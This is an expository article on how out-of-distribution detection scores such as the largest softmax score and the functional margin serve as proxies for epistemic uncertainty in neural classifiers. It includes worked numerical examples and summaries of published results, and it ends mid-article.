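# Out-of-distribution detection scores as proxies for epistemic uncertainty: largest softmax score, functional margin, last-layer distance and Gaussian covariance

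## What the scores are meant to stand for

An out-of-distribution detection score is a number computed for a single input to a trained classifier, usually to flag inputs unlike the training data. Practitioners also treat these scores as measures of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could remove. Used that way, the score is a proxy, an easily computed substitute for a quantity that is hard to compute. Four common proxies are the largest softmax score, the functional margin, the last-layer distance and the Gaussian covariance score. Each needs only one trained network, and two of them can rank the same pair of inputs in opposite orders.

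### One trained network

A neural classifier has two parts. A feature extractor turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector h, the last-layer features. A final linear layer then turns h into one number per class, the logits z₁, …, z_c, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. The softmax score of class j is

exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_c)).

*Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2019) describes the same division as a deep featurizer with a shallow classifier on top. After training, one pass through the network gives both the features and the softmax scores of a new input. The four proxies use nothing else except the stored features of the training examples or a summary of them.

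The established ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty take more computation than these scores. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, and the differences among their predictions serve as the estimate. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives five as the typical number of members, which means five training runs and five passes for every prediction. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution in place of each weight, which doubles the number of parameters if the distributions are Gaussian. The average over all possible weights has no closed form, so each prediction takes many passes with freshly sampled weights. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), which concerns predictors that output a set of probability distributions instead of one, states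 that many approaches have provided no epistemic uncertainty because the computation required was prohibitive. Four of the methods it uses for comparison train every ensemble member in full.

A score that uses only the last layer avoids this computation and also works on a network that somebody else trained. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists a family of such post-hoc scores, which need no retraining.

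### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a bettor knows that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, but doesn't know which. The bettor's probability of heads is 1/2 for both coins. Uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the outcome and no record of earlier tosses removes it. Uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic, and a single toss removes all of it. The predicted probability alone therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, and the same limitation applies to any score that depends only on a network's softmax output.

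For a classifier, an ambiguous input plays the role of the fair coin. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) imagine a network trained on photographs of cows and camels. A photograph of a cow or camel that is too blurry to classify has high aleatoric uncertainty, while a photograph of a screwdriver has high epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can also be high for a class that is in the training set. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a network trained on one cat and a hundred dogs misclassifies many cats, and training it on more cat photographs fixes this.

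The phrase "more data could remove" does not specify which data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where this matters. Every training example has the input 0, where the label is a fair coin toss. At the input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the labels at 0. The uncertainty about the label at 1 therefore stays at one full bit however many examples a researcher collects at 0, but observing one label at 1 removes it. This uncertainty is still epistemic in the sense that it comes from lack of knowledge. Young concludes that reducibility is a property of the uncertainty together with a way of collecting data. More data of the same kind may likewise fail to reduce the uncertainty at an input far from all training data.

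### Three meanings of "epistemic"

Researchers agree roughly on the definition in words and then attach different quantities to it.

**Low training density.** Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tie epistemic uncertainty to a model's lack of experience in certain regions of the feature space, and take it to be inversely proportional to the density of training examples there. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz express the same view by factoring the probability of an example into p(y | x) · p(x). The first factor, the probability of the label given the input, carries the aleatoric part. The second, how typical the input is regardless of its label, carries the epistemic part. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports some empirical support for this division. When networks were trained on increasingly large subsets of two image data sets, uncertainty computed from the density of features fell, as reducible uncertainty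 should, while the entropy of the softmax scores stayed roughly the same.

Density alone can mislead, though. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of electronic components tested between 10 and 120 °C, all of which failed above 100 °C. A component at 500 °C is very far from the data, but an engineer can be fairly certain it will fail. That certainty comes from an assumption about heat that the density of the data does not contain.

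**Spread of a posterior.** A posterior is the distribution over possible true functions that remains after seeing the data, given a prior, and the prior is where an assumption such as the one about heat enters. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the idea with several classifiers that all fit the same training set. They agree on the observed points, and epistemic uncertainty sits where their predictions differ. The standard measure comes from splitting the entropy of the label Y, with θ for the unknown true function:

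H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ).

All terms are conditional on the training data. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew θ, so it is aleatoric. The last term, the mutual information, is how much knowing θ would reduce the uncertainty on average, so it is epistemic. The three terms are 1, 1 and 0 bits for the fair coin, and 1, 0 and 1 bits for the trick coin if both versions are equally likely.

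Even so, "spread" can mean more than one thing. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner in the trick-coin situation, with two hypotheses left, probability 0 and probability 1. Mutual information is at its maximum here. An alternative set of axioms ties epistemic uncertainty to the number of remaining models, which makes it close to zero because almost every model has been ruled out. The value of a density-based measure depends on how much data lay near the input, which the example does not specify.

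The **regret** of a predictor at an input is its expected error there minus the expected error of the best possible predictor at the same input. It depends on the true label distribution, which an ordinary data set with one label per input does not reveal. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to test other scores and also explains how it relates to the posterior. For a predictor that averages over its posterior, mutual information equals the expected regret under log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label), and posterior variance equals the expected regret under squared loss. In the trick coin example, a forecast of 1/2 has a log loss of one bit whichever version the coin is, and the best forecast has a loss of zero, so the regret is one bit, the same as the mutual information.

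A single trained network is not such a predictor. Its regret includes mistakes caused by a poor architecture or incomplete training, and a confident network can have large regret at an input without any sign of it in the output. Posterior spread is therefore a forecast of regret, and that forecast depends on the prior.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) criticize the two-way division itself. They call existing discussions incoherent because researchers use "epistemic" for density-based, information-based and variance-based quantities. They also point out that mutual information only estimates how far a model's predictive entropy would fall with unlimited new data, and that this estimate can be badly off when there is little data. They propose starting with a decision and a loss function and deriving the measure of uncertainty from those.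 The terms are still useful because lack of knowledge and randomness are different things, but saying "this score measures epistemic uncertainty" is incomplete without specifying one of the quantities above.

### Out-of-distribution detection and AUROC

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. An OOD detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as OOD if the score exceeds a threshold. Benchmarks take in-distribution inputs from the test split of the training data set, and OOD inputs from elsewhere, such as another data set or classes left out of training. For a network trained on the ten everyday categories of CIFAR-10, a "near" OOD set might be the photographs of CIFAR-100, which show other categories, and a "far" one the handwritten digits of MNIST.

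*probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, gives the argument for using out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to test measures of epistemic uncertainty. An input from a distribution the predictor was not trained on is the prototypical case of ignorance, so a sound measure should be systematically higher on such inputs than on those from the training distribution. OOD detection does not require the true label probabilities, so it is far easier to run than a comparison with regret.

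The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake, over all thresholds. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting one half. For example, if three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. If a low score means uncertainty, as with the largest softmax score, the evaluator reverses the sign first.

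The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It stays the same if every score is multiplied by a thousand, or if the OOD inputs change order among themselves, as long as each one still ranks above or below the same in-distribution inputs.

### The four scores

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz include all four scores in a comparison of epistemic uncertainty estimates, under the short names "largest", "functional", "distance" and "covariance".

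- The **largest softmax score**, also called maximum softmax probability, is the highest of the class scores, and a low value counts as uncertainty.
- The **functional margin**, or softmax gap, is the difference between the two highest softmax scores, and a small difference counts as uncertainty.
- The **last-layer distance** is how far an input's last-layer features lie from those of the nearest training examples.
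- The **Gaussian covariance score** uses the covariance of the training features, either to compute the variance of a Bayesian linear model or to measure distance from a fitted Gaussian.

The labels are open to dispute. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, treat the softmax vector as a description of aleatoric uncertainty and look for epistemic uncertainty elsewhere.

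### What a good proxy must do

A proxy for epistemic uncertainty should be high where training data are scarce. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, reported that the epistemic uncertainty of their Bayesian networks rose considerably on test images far from the training set, while aleatoric uncertainty did not. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tests for the same behaviour by leaving the outermost fifth of the inputs without training data. Valdenegro-Toro points out that there can also be holes within a training set, such as breeds missing from a collection of cats and dogs. A proxy should be high in those as well.

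The score should also be low near well-covered training points. Coverage matters because a hundred labelled examples near an input support a firmer conclusion than one. A score that drops to its minimum at a single training example, and stays there when ninety-nine more are added, does not reflect how much data the region holds. The score should also be low where two classes overlap and examples are plentiful, because the uncertainty that remains there is aleatoric.

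Finally, a proxy should rank the regions between these extremes correctly. Someone who can label only fifty new inputs has to choose among thousands of moderately unfamiliar ones, using the ranking within that group. A high AUROC is weak evidence that this ranking is right, because AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups and depends little on the order within each.

### Six training examples

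A data set small enough for exact arithmetic makes it possible to compare the scores at the same points. Six training examples have one-dimensional last-layer features. Those at −3, −2 and −1 belong to class A, and those at 1, 2 and 3 to class B. At a feature value h the classifier gives class B the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2h)),

which is what softmax produces from the logits −h for class A and h for class B. The decision boundary lies at 0. Four query points cover the situations of interest.

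| Query feature h | Position | Probability of class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | in the gap between the classes | 0.5 |
| 1 | on the training example nearest the gap | 0.881 |
| 3 | on the outermost training example | 0.998 |
| 6 | three units beyond the last training example | 0.999994 |

A good proxy should be higher at 0 and 6 than at 1 and 3. Each training point has only one example, so uncertainty there is low only in relative terms.

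Whether 0 or 6 should get the higher uncertainty score depends on what "epistemic" means. If it means low data density, 6 should score higher, because it is three units from the nearest example and 0 is only one unit away. A posterior over rules can reverse the order. Suppose the prior allows only rules with a single cut, with class A below it and class B above. The six examples place the cut somewhere between −1 and 1, so the remaining rules differ at 0 but all give class B at 6, as with the overheated component. If the prior also allows the label to change again somewhere beyond 3, the label at 6 is like Young's hidden bit, and it may stay uncertain however many examples are added between −3 and 3.

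If the true label at each point is fixed, the classifier's log-loss regret at 0 is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) whichever label is true. At 6, the regret is 0.000006 if the true label is B and 12.0 if it is A.

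## The largest softmax score

The largest softmax score of an input with logits z₁, …, z_c is

max_j exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_c)).

Dividing top and bottom by the largest exponential gives an equivalent form that is easier to work with,

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_j)),

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one, and g_j is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. The score is 1/c if all the gaps are zero, and it approaches 1 as they grow.

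### A baseline for detection

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the score as a simple baseline for predicting which test inputs a classifier gets wrong and for detecting OOD inputs. Correct predictions tended to have higher scores than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. In OOD detection, a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.95 against photographs of scenes, and one trained on MNIST digits reached 0.85 against letters in various typefaces. Results on text varied more. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal reached 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper text.

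Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against treating the score as a direct measure of confidence. When they fed random Gaussian noise to the digit classifier, the average score was 0.91. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. A detector can therefore separate OOD from in-distribution inputs well even if its scores on OOD inputs are much too high.

### Doubt between known classes

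Softmax scores sum to one over the training classes, so they leave no probability for "none of these". A network trained only on cows and camels will still divide all the probability between those two classes when given a photograph of a screwdriver. For inputs from the training distribution, the largest softmax score of a well-calibrated classifier is the probability that the predicted label is right, as Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz explain. But even a well-calibrated classifier has no way to recognize an input that belongs to none of its classes.

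In the six-example data set the logits are −h and h, so the gap between them is 2|h| and the largest softmax score is 1 / (1 + exp(−2|h|)).

| Query feature h | Largest softmax score | One minus the score | Distance to nearest training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 | 3 |

The score depends only on the distance from the decision boundary. If uncertainty is measured as one minus the score, it is about 19,000 times as high at the training example at 1 as at 6, where there is no training data. If we treat the six training examples as in-distribution inputs and the points 0 and 6 as OOD inputs, the score ranks 0 as more uncertain than all six examples and 6 as less uncertain than all six. The AUROC is therefore 6/12, which is chance level.

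The low score at 0 is appropriate because there are no examples between the classes, but the lack of examples doesn't cause it. If a researcher added a thousand examples at 0, half labeled A and half labeled B, the uncertainty there would become almost entirely aleatoric, and the score would still be 0.5.

The score can also stay the same when data is added. Suppose the researcher labels a hundred inputs at each of the six training features and always gets the same label as before. The average training loss is then the same function of the weights as it was with six examples, so minimizing it gives the same final layer and the same four scores, although there is a hundred times as much evidence at each point.

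### Overconfidence far from the data

The high score at 6 is an example of a general result. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for almost any input x, the largest softmax score of a ReLU network at αx tends to 1 as α tends to infinity. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t) for input t. The proof has four steps.

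1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to one linear map plus a constant, so the logits are Vx + a. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many patterns. These divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own V and a.
2. As α grows, the point αx moves outward along a straight ray. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in a single region for good.
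3. In that last region the logit of class j is α(v_j · x) + a_j, where v_j is the j-th row of V. Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. The gap between the logits of k and j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j). The first term grows in proportion to α and the second is constant, so the gap grows without limit.
4. Every term exp(−g_j) in the score therefore goes to zero, and the score goes to 1.

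If we treat h as the input in the running example, doubling the outermost training input from 3 to 6 raises the gap from 6 to 12, and doubling it again raises the gap to 24.

The theorem requires a piecewise linear network, which covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, as well as max and average pooling. No region's V may have two identical rows, because the gap between those two classes' logits would stay constant as α grows. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. "Almost any" excludes the directions in which two classes tie for the largest v · x, such as that of a ray along a decision boundary. The scale factor α must also be free to grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness.

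Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not stop a gap between logits from growing without limit, because it divides all logits by a constant T.

Hein and colleagues also measured how far out the effect begins by multiplying random noise images by increasing factors until the largest softmax score reached 0.999. The median factor over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then trained other networks to give every class an equal score on noise images, including noise altered to produce high confidence. The median factor rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST and 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

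The problem comes from the shape of the logits, not from softmax itself. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) centred on the training examples x_i. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the score falls to about 1/c. In the running example, let each class's logit be the sum of the bumps at its own three examples, with γ = 1. The largest softmax score is now 0.797 at 1 and 0.800 at 3, which are training points, and lower in the empty regions, at 0.5 for 0 and 0.50003 for 6.

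High confidence far from the data can be correct, since class B is the right answer at 6 if the true rule has a single cut. But the score rises along the ray whether or not the data support such a rule, so it can't distinguish a justified extrapolation from an unjustified one.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem covers only ReLU-type networks and does not automatically extend to smooth activation functions. They measured a network that uses GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, and found that its output diverged in both directions. A single GELU unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, which suggests that the network's output should grow in one direction and flatten in the other.

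Layer normalization has a larger effect. It rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying the input by a constant. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analyzed infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. They showed that with at least one layer normalization, the expected output is bounded over all inputs for any training set, while without one it is unbounded for some training sets. In their small regression experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the outputs of normalized networks soon levelled off. In a classifier, bounded logits would keep the score below some limit less than 1, but that limit could still be high. With two classes, a gap of 12 between the logits already gives a score of 0.999994.

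The restriction to unbounded inputs also matters less in some applications than it does for images. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to predictions that take time, which has no maximum value, as an input. In its experiments on synthetic and real data, predictions had already reached their limiting distribution at practically relevant horizons, such as a few years beyond the time points given to the model.

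### Why unfamiliar images often score low

In the running example, OOD inputs with features near 0 would give an AUROC of 1, and OOD inputs with features near 6 would give an AUROC of 0. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average score of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.85. This result is closer to the first case, although the theorem might suggest that the second is typical.

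*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) collects statements by other researchers that softmax outputs can't capture epistemic uncertainty, and sets out to explain why the same outputs regularly reach an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 in OOD detection. The sceptical view persists in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), which gives a similar list, including a line from Pearce's own doctoral thesis that "standard NNs cannot estimate epistemic uncertainty."

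Their explanation starts from the geometry of the last layer. If the constants in the final layer are close to zero, as they found in trained networks, the logit of class j is

‖w_j‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_j,

where w_j is the weight vector of the class, h is the feature vector and θ_j is the angle between them. The length ‖h‖ multiplies every gap, so shorter feature vectors mean lower scores. Moving from 3 to 1.5 in the running example lowers the score from 0.9975 to 0.953.

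Pearce and colleagues argue that a trained network's filters respond most strongly to the patterns that distinguish the training classes. Unfamiliar images usually lack these patterns or combine them in unusual ways, so their feature vectors tend to be shorter or to point between the class weight vectors. To test this, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and ran it on more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest scores were noisy, but all had digit-like features.

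Detection also depends on how the final layer's weight vectors are arranged. In trained networks these vectors have similar lengths and are spread roughly evenly, which leaves a large low-confidence region between the classes. Pearce and colleagues froze the final layer in several arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three MNIST digits. Test accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but only the even arrangement and a freely trained final layer gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing images.

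On this account, two-dimensional illustrations of overconfidence are misleading because the obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions is to scale up a training example, as the theorem does. An unfamiliar photograph has the same pixel range as a familiar one and differs in content. This is a good reply for ordinary photographs, but a limited pixel range does not rule out high scores on unfamiliar inputs. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise images back to the valid range, ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of them a score above 0.95.

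More recent experiments support the claim about short feature vectors. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with only two last-layer features so they could plot them directly. House-number images gathered near the origin, where the gaps between logits are small. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports the same tendency in networks trained without class labels, so the effect doesn't depend on them. After training on CIFAR-10, feature vectors were slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 images than for the training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images.

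Ding and colleagues also showed that the training loss affects how well the score works. They divided the logits in the loss by the average distance of the features from the decision boundaries. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC of the largest softmax score rose from 0.880 to 0.929 on near OOD sets and from 0.907 to 0.967 on far ones. With the much larger ImageNet-1K, it rose from 0.852 to 0.932 on far sets but only from 0.760 to 0.769 on near ones.

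### Where the remaining errors come from

Pearce and colleagues attributed the failures of softmax confidence to three causes. The first is saturation, where many scores round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. In the running example, this happens from about h = 9 in single-precision arithmetic. The second is extrapolation, where an OOD input has features outside the training clusters but in a high-confidence region, like the point 6. The third is overlap, where an OOD input has the same features as a training input, so no score based on the last layer can separate them.

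To estimate how much each cause contributes, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five data sets and used the other four as OOD sets. They compared softmax confidence with a density score from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the last-layer features. The density score flags inputs that lie outside the training clusters in any direction. Its advantage over the softmax therefore measures the AUROC lost to extrapolation, and its remaining gap to a perfect AUROC measures the loss from overlap.

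| Training set | AUROC, largest softmax score | AUROC, feature density | Loss attributed to extrapolation | Loss attributed to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.874 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.907 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.854 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.877 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

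The extrapolation column uses the entropy of the softmax scores, which did slightly better than the largest score, with a mean of 0.884. Saturation did not hurt performance in these networks.

On average, overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation, which Pearce and colleagues present as contrary to the common intuition in the field. However, extrapolation was the larger problem on the two simplest of the five data sets.

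The method also has two weaknesses. It counts anything the density model misses as overlap, although Pearce and colleagues tuned that model extensively for AUROC. The extrapolation column also includes a different kind of error, because ambiguous training images have low scores, which makes them hard to tell from OOD images.

In one of their examples of overlap, a network trained on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently mapped handwritten digits to the features of ankle boots, with high confidence. This is likely because, as Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe, classifiers tend to discard information that does not help separate the training classes, including information that would mark an input as unfamiliar.

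Broader training may preserve more of the information that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of five specialized data sets, such as satellite images or flowers. The mean AUROC was 0.990 for the largest softmax score and 1.000 for feature density, but the test was probably easier because these data sets differ so much from one another.

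In extrapolation, by contrast, the last layer still holds the information that the softmax loses. Suppose the running example had a second feature that was close to 0 for every training example and had no weight in either logit. An input with features (3, 50) would have the same score, 0.9975, as the training example at (3, 0). Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, found useful information in this discarded part of the features. They removed the component along the predicted class's weight vector and looked at the direction of the remainder. This direction was characteristic of the class for in-distribution images but not for OOD images, even when the logits gave a confident prediction. The largest softmax score does not capture such differences, and its AUROC averaged 0.792 over their five combinations of network and training set.

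## The functional margin

The functional margin of an input is its highest softmax score minus its second highest. It is 0 when two classes tie for the highest score and approaches 1 as one class's score approaches 1.

The quantity has several names. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz call it "functional". Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, call it the softmax gap and reverse its sign, so that a high value means uncertainty. In software testing, it is called the Prediction-Confidence Score, as in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022). Active learning researchers, who used it long before, call it the margin.

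### Output gaps and distances

The word "margin" also refers to two related quantities. The logit gap g is the highest logit minus the second highest. Since the second-highest softmax score equals the highest times exp(−g), the functional margin is

s · (1 − exp(−g)),

where s is the largest softmax score.

The geometrical margin is the distance from an input to a decision boundary, which *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines as the smallest displacement of the input that makes two classes tie. In a linear layer, the distance to the boundary between classes j and k is |z_j − z_k| / ‖w_j − w_k‖. A deep network has curved boundaries, and *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) describes the exact distance as intractable. Both papers therefore approximate the network by a linear function around the input, which gives the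 logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. The distance also depends on where it is measured, because a point can be far from the boundary in a hidden layer and close to it in pixel space.

In the six-example data set, a point with feature h lies at a distance |h| from the boundary and has a functional margin of tanh(|h|). Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the boundary at 0, so the point h = 0.5 is still 0.5 away from it, but its functional margin rises from 0.462 to 0.9999.

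In experiments by Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, the functional margin detected OOD inputs better than the geometrical margin. They trained networks on five of the ten classes in each of four image data sets and used the other five classes as OOD inputs. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.92 for the functional margin and between 0.66 and 0.77 for the geometrical margin. Even an exact distance to the boundary would be a poor measure of missing data, because the empty region around 6 is farther from the boundary than any training example.

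### Relation to the largest softmax score

With two classes, the second score is one minus the first, so the margin is

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1.

The margin increases with s, so it ranks any set of inputs in the same order as the largest score and always has the same AUROC. In the running example, the margin is 0 at 0, 0.762 at 1, 0.995 at 3 and 0.99999 at 6. Like the largest score, it is overconfident far from the data and has an AUROC at chance level.

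With three classes, the largest softmax score and the margin can disagree about which input is more uncertain. The scores (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same largest score, but their margins are 0 and 0.25. (Softmax never gives exactly 0, but it can come arbitrarily close.) The two measures can also rank inputs in opposite orders. The scores (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) are more uncertain than (0.5, 0.5, 0) by the largest score (0.4 versus 0.5) but less uncertain by the margin (0.1 versus 0).

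The largest softmax score and the margin can disagree less as confidence grows. With c classes and a largest score of s, the runner-up's score is lowest when the other classes share the remaining probability equally, and highest when the runner-up takes all of the remainder or ties with the top class. The margin therefore lies between max(0, 2s − 1) and (cs − 1)/(c − 1). For three classes and s = 0.5, these limits are 0 and 0.25, the two cases above. For ten classes and s = 0.99, they are 0.980 and 0.989. On a test set where most predictions are confident, the two scores will differ mainly on the few inputs with less confident predictions.

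Neither ranking is better for every purpose. If the classifier is well calibrated, its predicted label is wrong half the time for both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), as the largest score indicates. The margin also shows how close the second-largest score is, which matters more for choosing which examples to label next.

### Margin sampling in active learning

In active learning, a learner chooses which unlabelled inputs a person should label. The most common strategy, uncertainty sampling, scores every input in a pool with the current model, requests labels for the most uncertain ones, retrains the model and repeats. *Minimum-Margin Active Learning* (2019) credits the margin-based version to Scheffer and colleagues (2001) and describes it as popular and well regarded. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) gives the usual argument for it, which is that the largest score takes only the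 top class into account, whereas a label for an input with a small margin helps the model tell the leading classes apart.

That argument assumes that another label would be informative. If the labels near an input are random, the model learns very little from another one. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, therefore conjectured that a learner should choose inputs by their epistemic uncertainty alone.

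Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) tested this in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, using ten data sets with two classes each. They started with labels for 10% of the data, used the learner to select more examples to label from a pool of another 80%, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Their standard method ranked inputs by entropy, which gives the same order as the margin when there are two classes.

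The results depended on the classifier. With a Parzen window classifier, which predicts from the labels of nearby training examples, choosing by epistemic uncertainty worked best, choosing by aleatoric uncertainty worked worst, and the standard method came in between. The gain from epistemic uncertainty over the standard method was modest but consistent, and larger with decision trees. With logistic regression, all three methods did about equally well and beat random selection. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because a linear boundary settles early, after which every method picks inputs close to it.

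Margin sampling can also do worse than random selection. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) proves this for linear classifiers when the inputs have many dimensions relative to the number of labeled examples and the margins come from a model trained on a small initial set.

### Noisy labels and missing data

A small margin need not mean a lack of data. Suppose a region of feature space holds n training examples, of which k belong to class B and the rest to class A. If a classifier gives the whole region one prediction, it minimizes the average log loss by giving class B the probability k/n. Its margin is then |2k/n − 1|, which depends on the proportion of examples in class B and not on the number of examples.

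A Bayesian treatment keeps the number. Let θ be the true probability of class B in the region, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and its variance is

(k + 1)(n − k + 1) / ((n + 2)² (n + 3)).

The last column of the table gives the mutual information between θ and the next label.

| Examples in the region | Margin from raw frequency | Posterior standard deviation of θ | Mutual information (bits) |
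|---|---|---|---|
| 2, both class B | 1 | 0.194 | 0.150 |
| 10, evenly split | 0 | 0.139 | 0.058 |
| 100, all class B | 1 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 10,000, evenly split | 0 | 0.005 | 0.00007 |

With an even split, the standard deviation is 1 / (2√(n + 3)). It falls from 0.139 to 0.005 as the number of examples, n, grows from 10 to 10,000, while the margin stays at 0.

The margin also ranks some regions by epistemic uncertainty in the wrong order. A region with two examples that agree gets the highest possible margin, so it scores as less uncertain than the region with 10,000 evenly split examples, even though its posterior standard deviation is about 39 times as high. Someone who used the margin to decide where to collect data would add labels to the evenly split region, where they are least useful.

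Smoothing the frequencies does not correct the order. The posterior mean for the two agreeing examples is 0.75, which gives a margin of 0.5, well above 0. The choice of prior matters more. A Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, which favors nearly deterministic labels, gives a standard deviation of 0.116 for the two agreeing examples and 0.149 for the ten split ones, so the margin orders those two regions correctly. But the 10,000 split examples still have a standard deviation of only 0.005, so the margin misorders that region.

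Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a prior. They compare one example of each class with a hundred of each, and describe the uncertainty as largely epistemic in the first case and aleatoric in the second. For each possible θ, they take the smaller of two numbers: how well θ fits the data relative to the best fit, and how far it favours a given class (2θ − 1 for class B, 1 − 2θ for class A). The largest value over all θ is the support for that class, and the epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two classes' supports. This is 0.62 for one example of each class and 0.14 for a hundred of each, while the margin is 0 in both cases.

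How much this confusion harms OOD detection depends on how many training inputs are ambiguous. Pearce and colleagues discuss an experiment on Ambiguous-MNIST, a data set with images generated to lie between two digits and carry conflicting labels. Softmax confidence still reached an AUROC of 0.84, which is well above chance, though Pearce and colleagues call it modest.

### Finding likely mistakes

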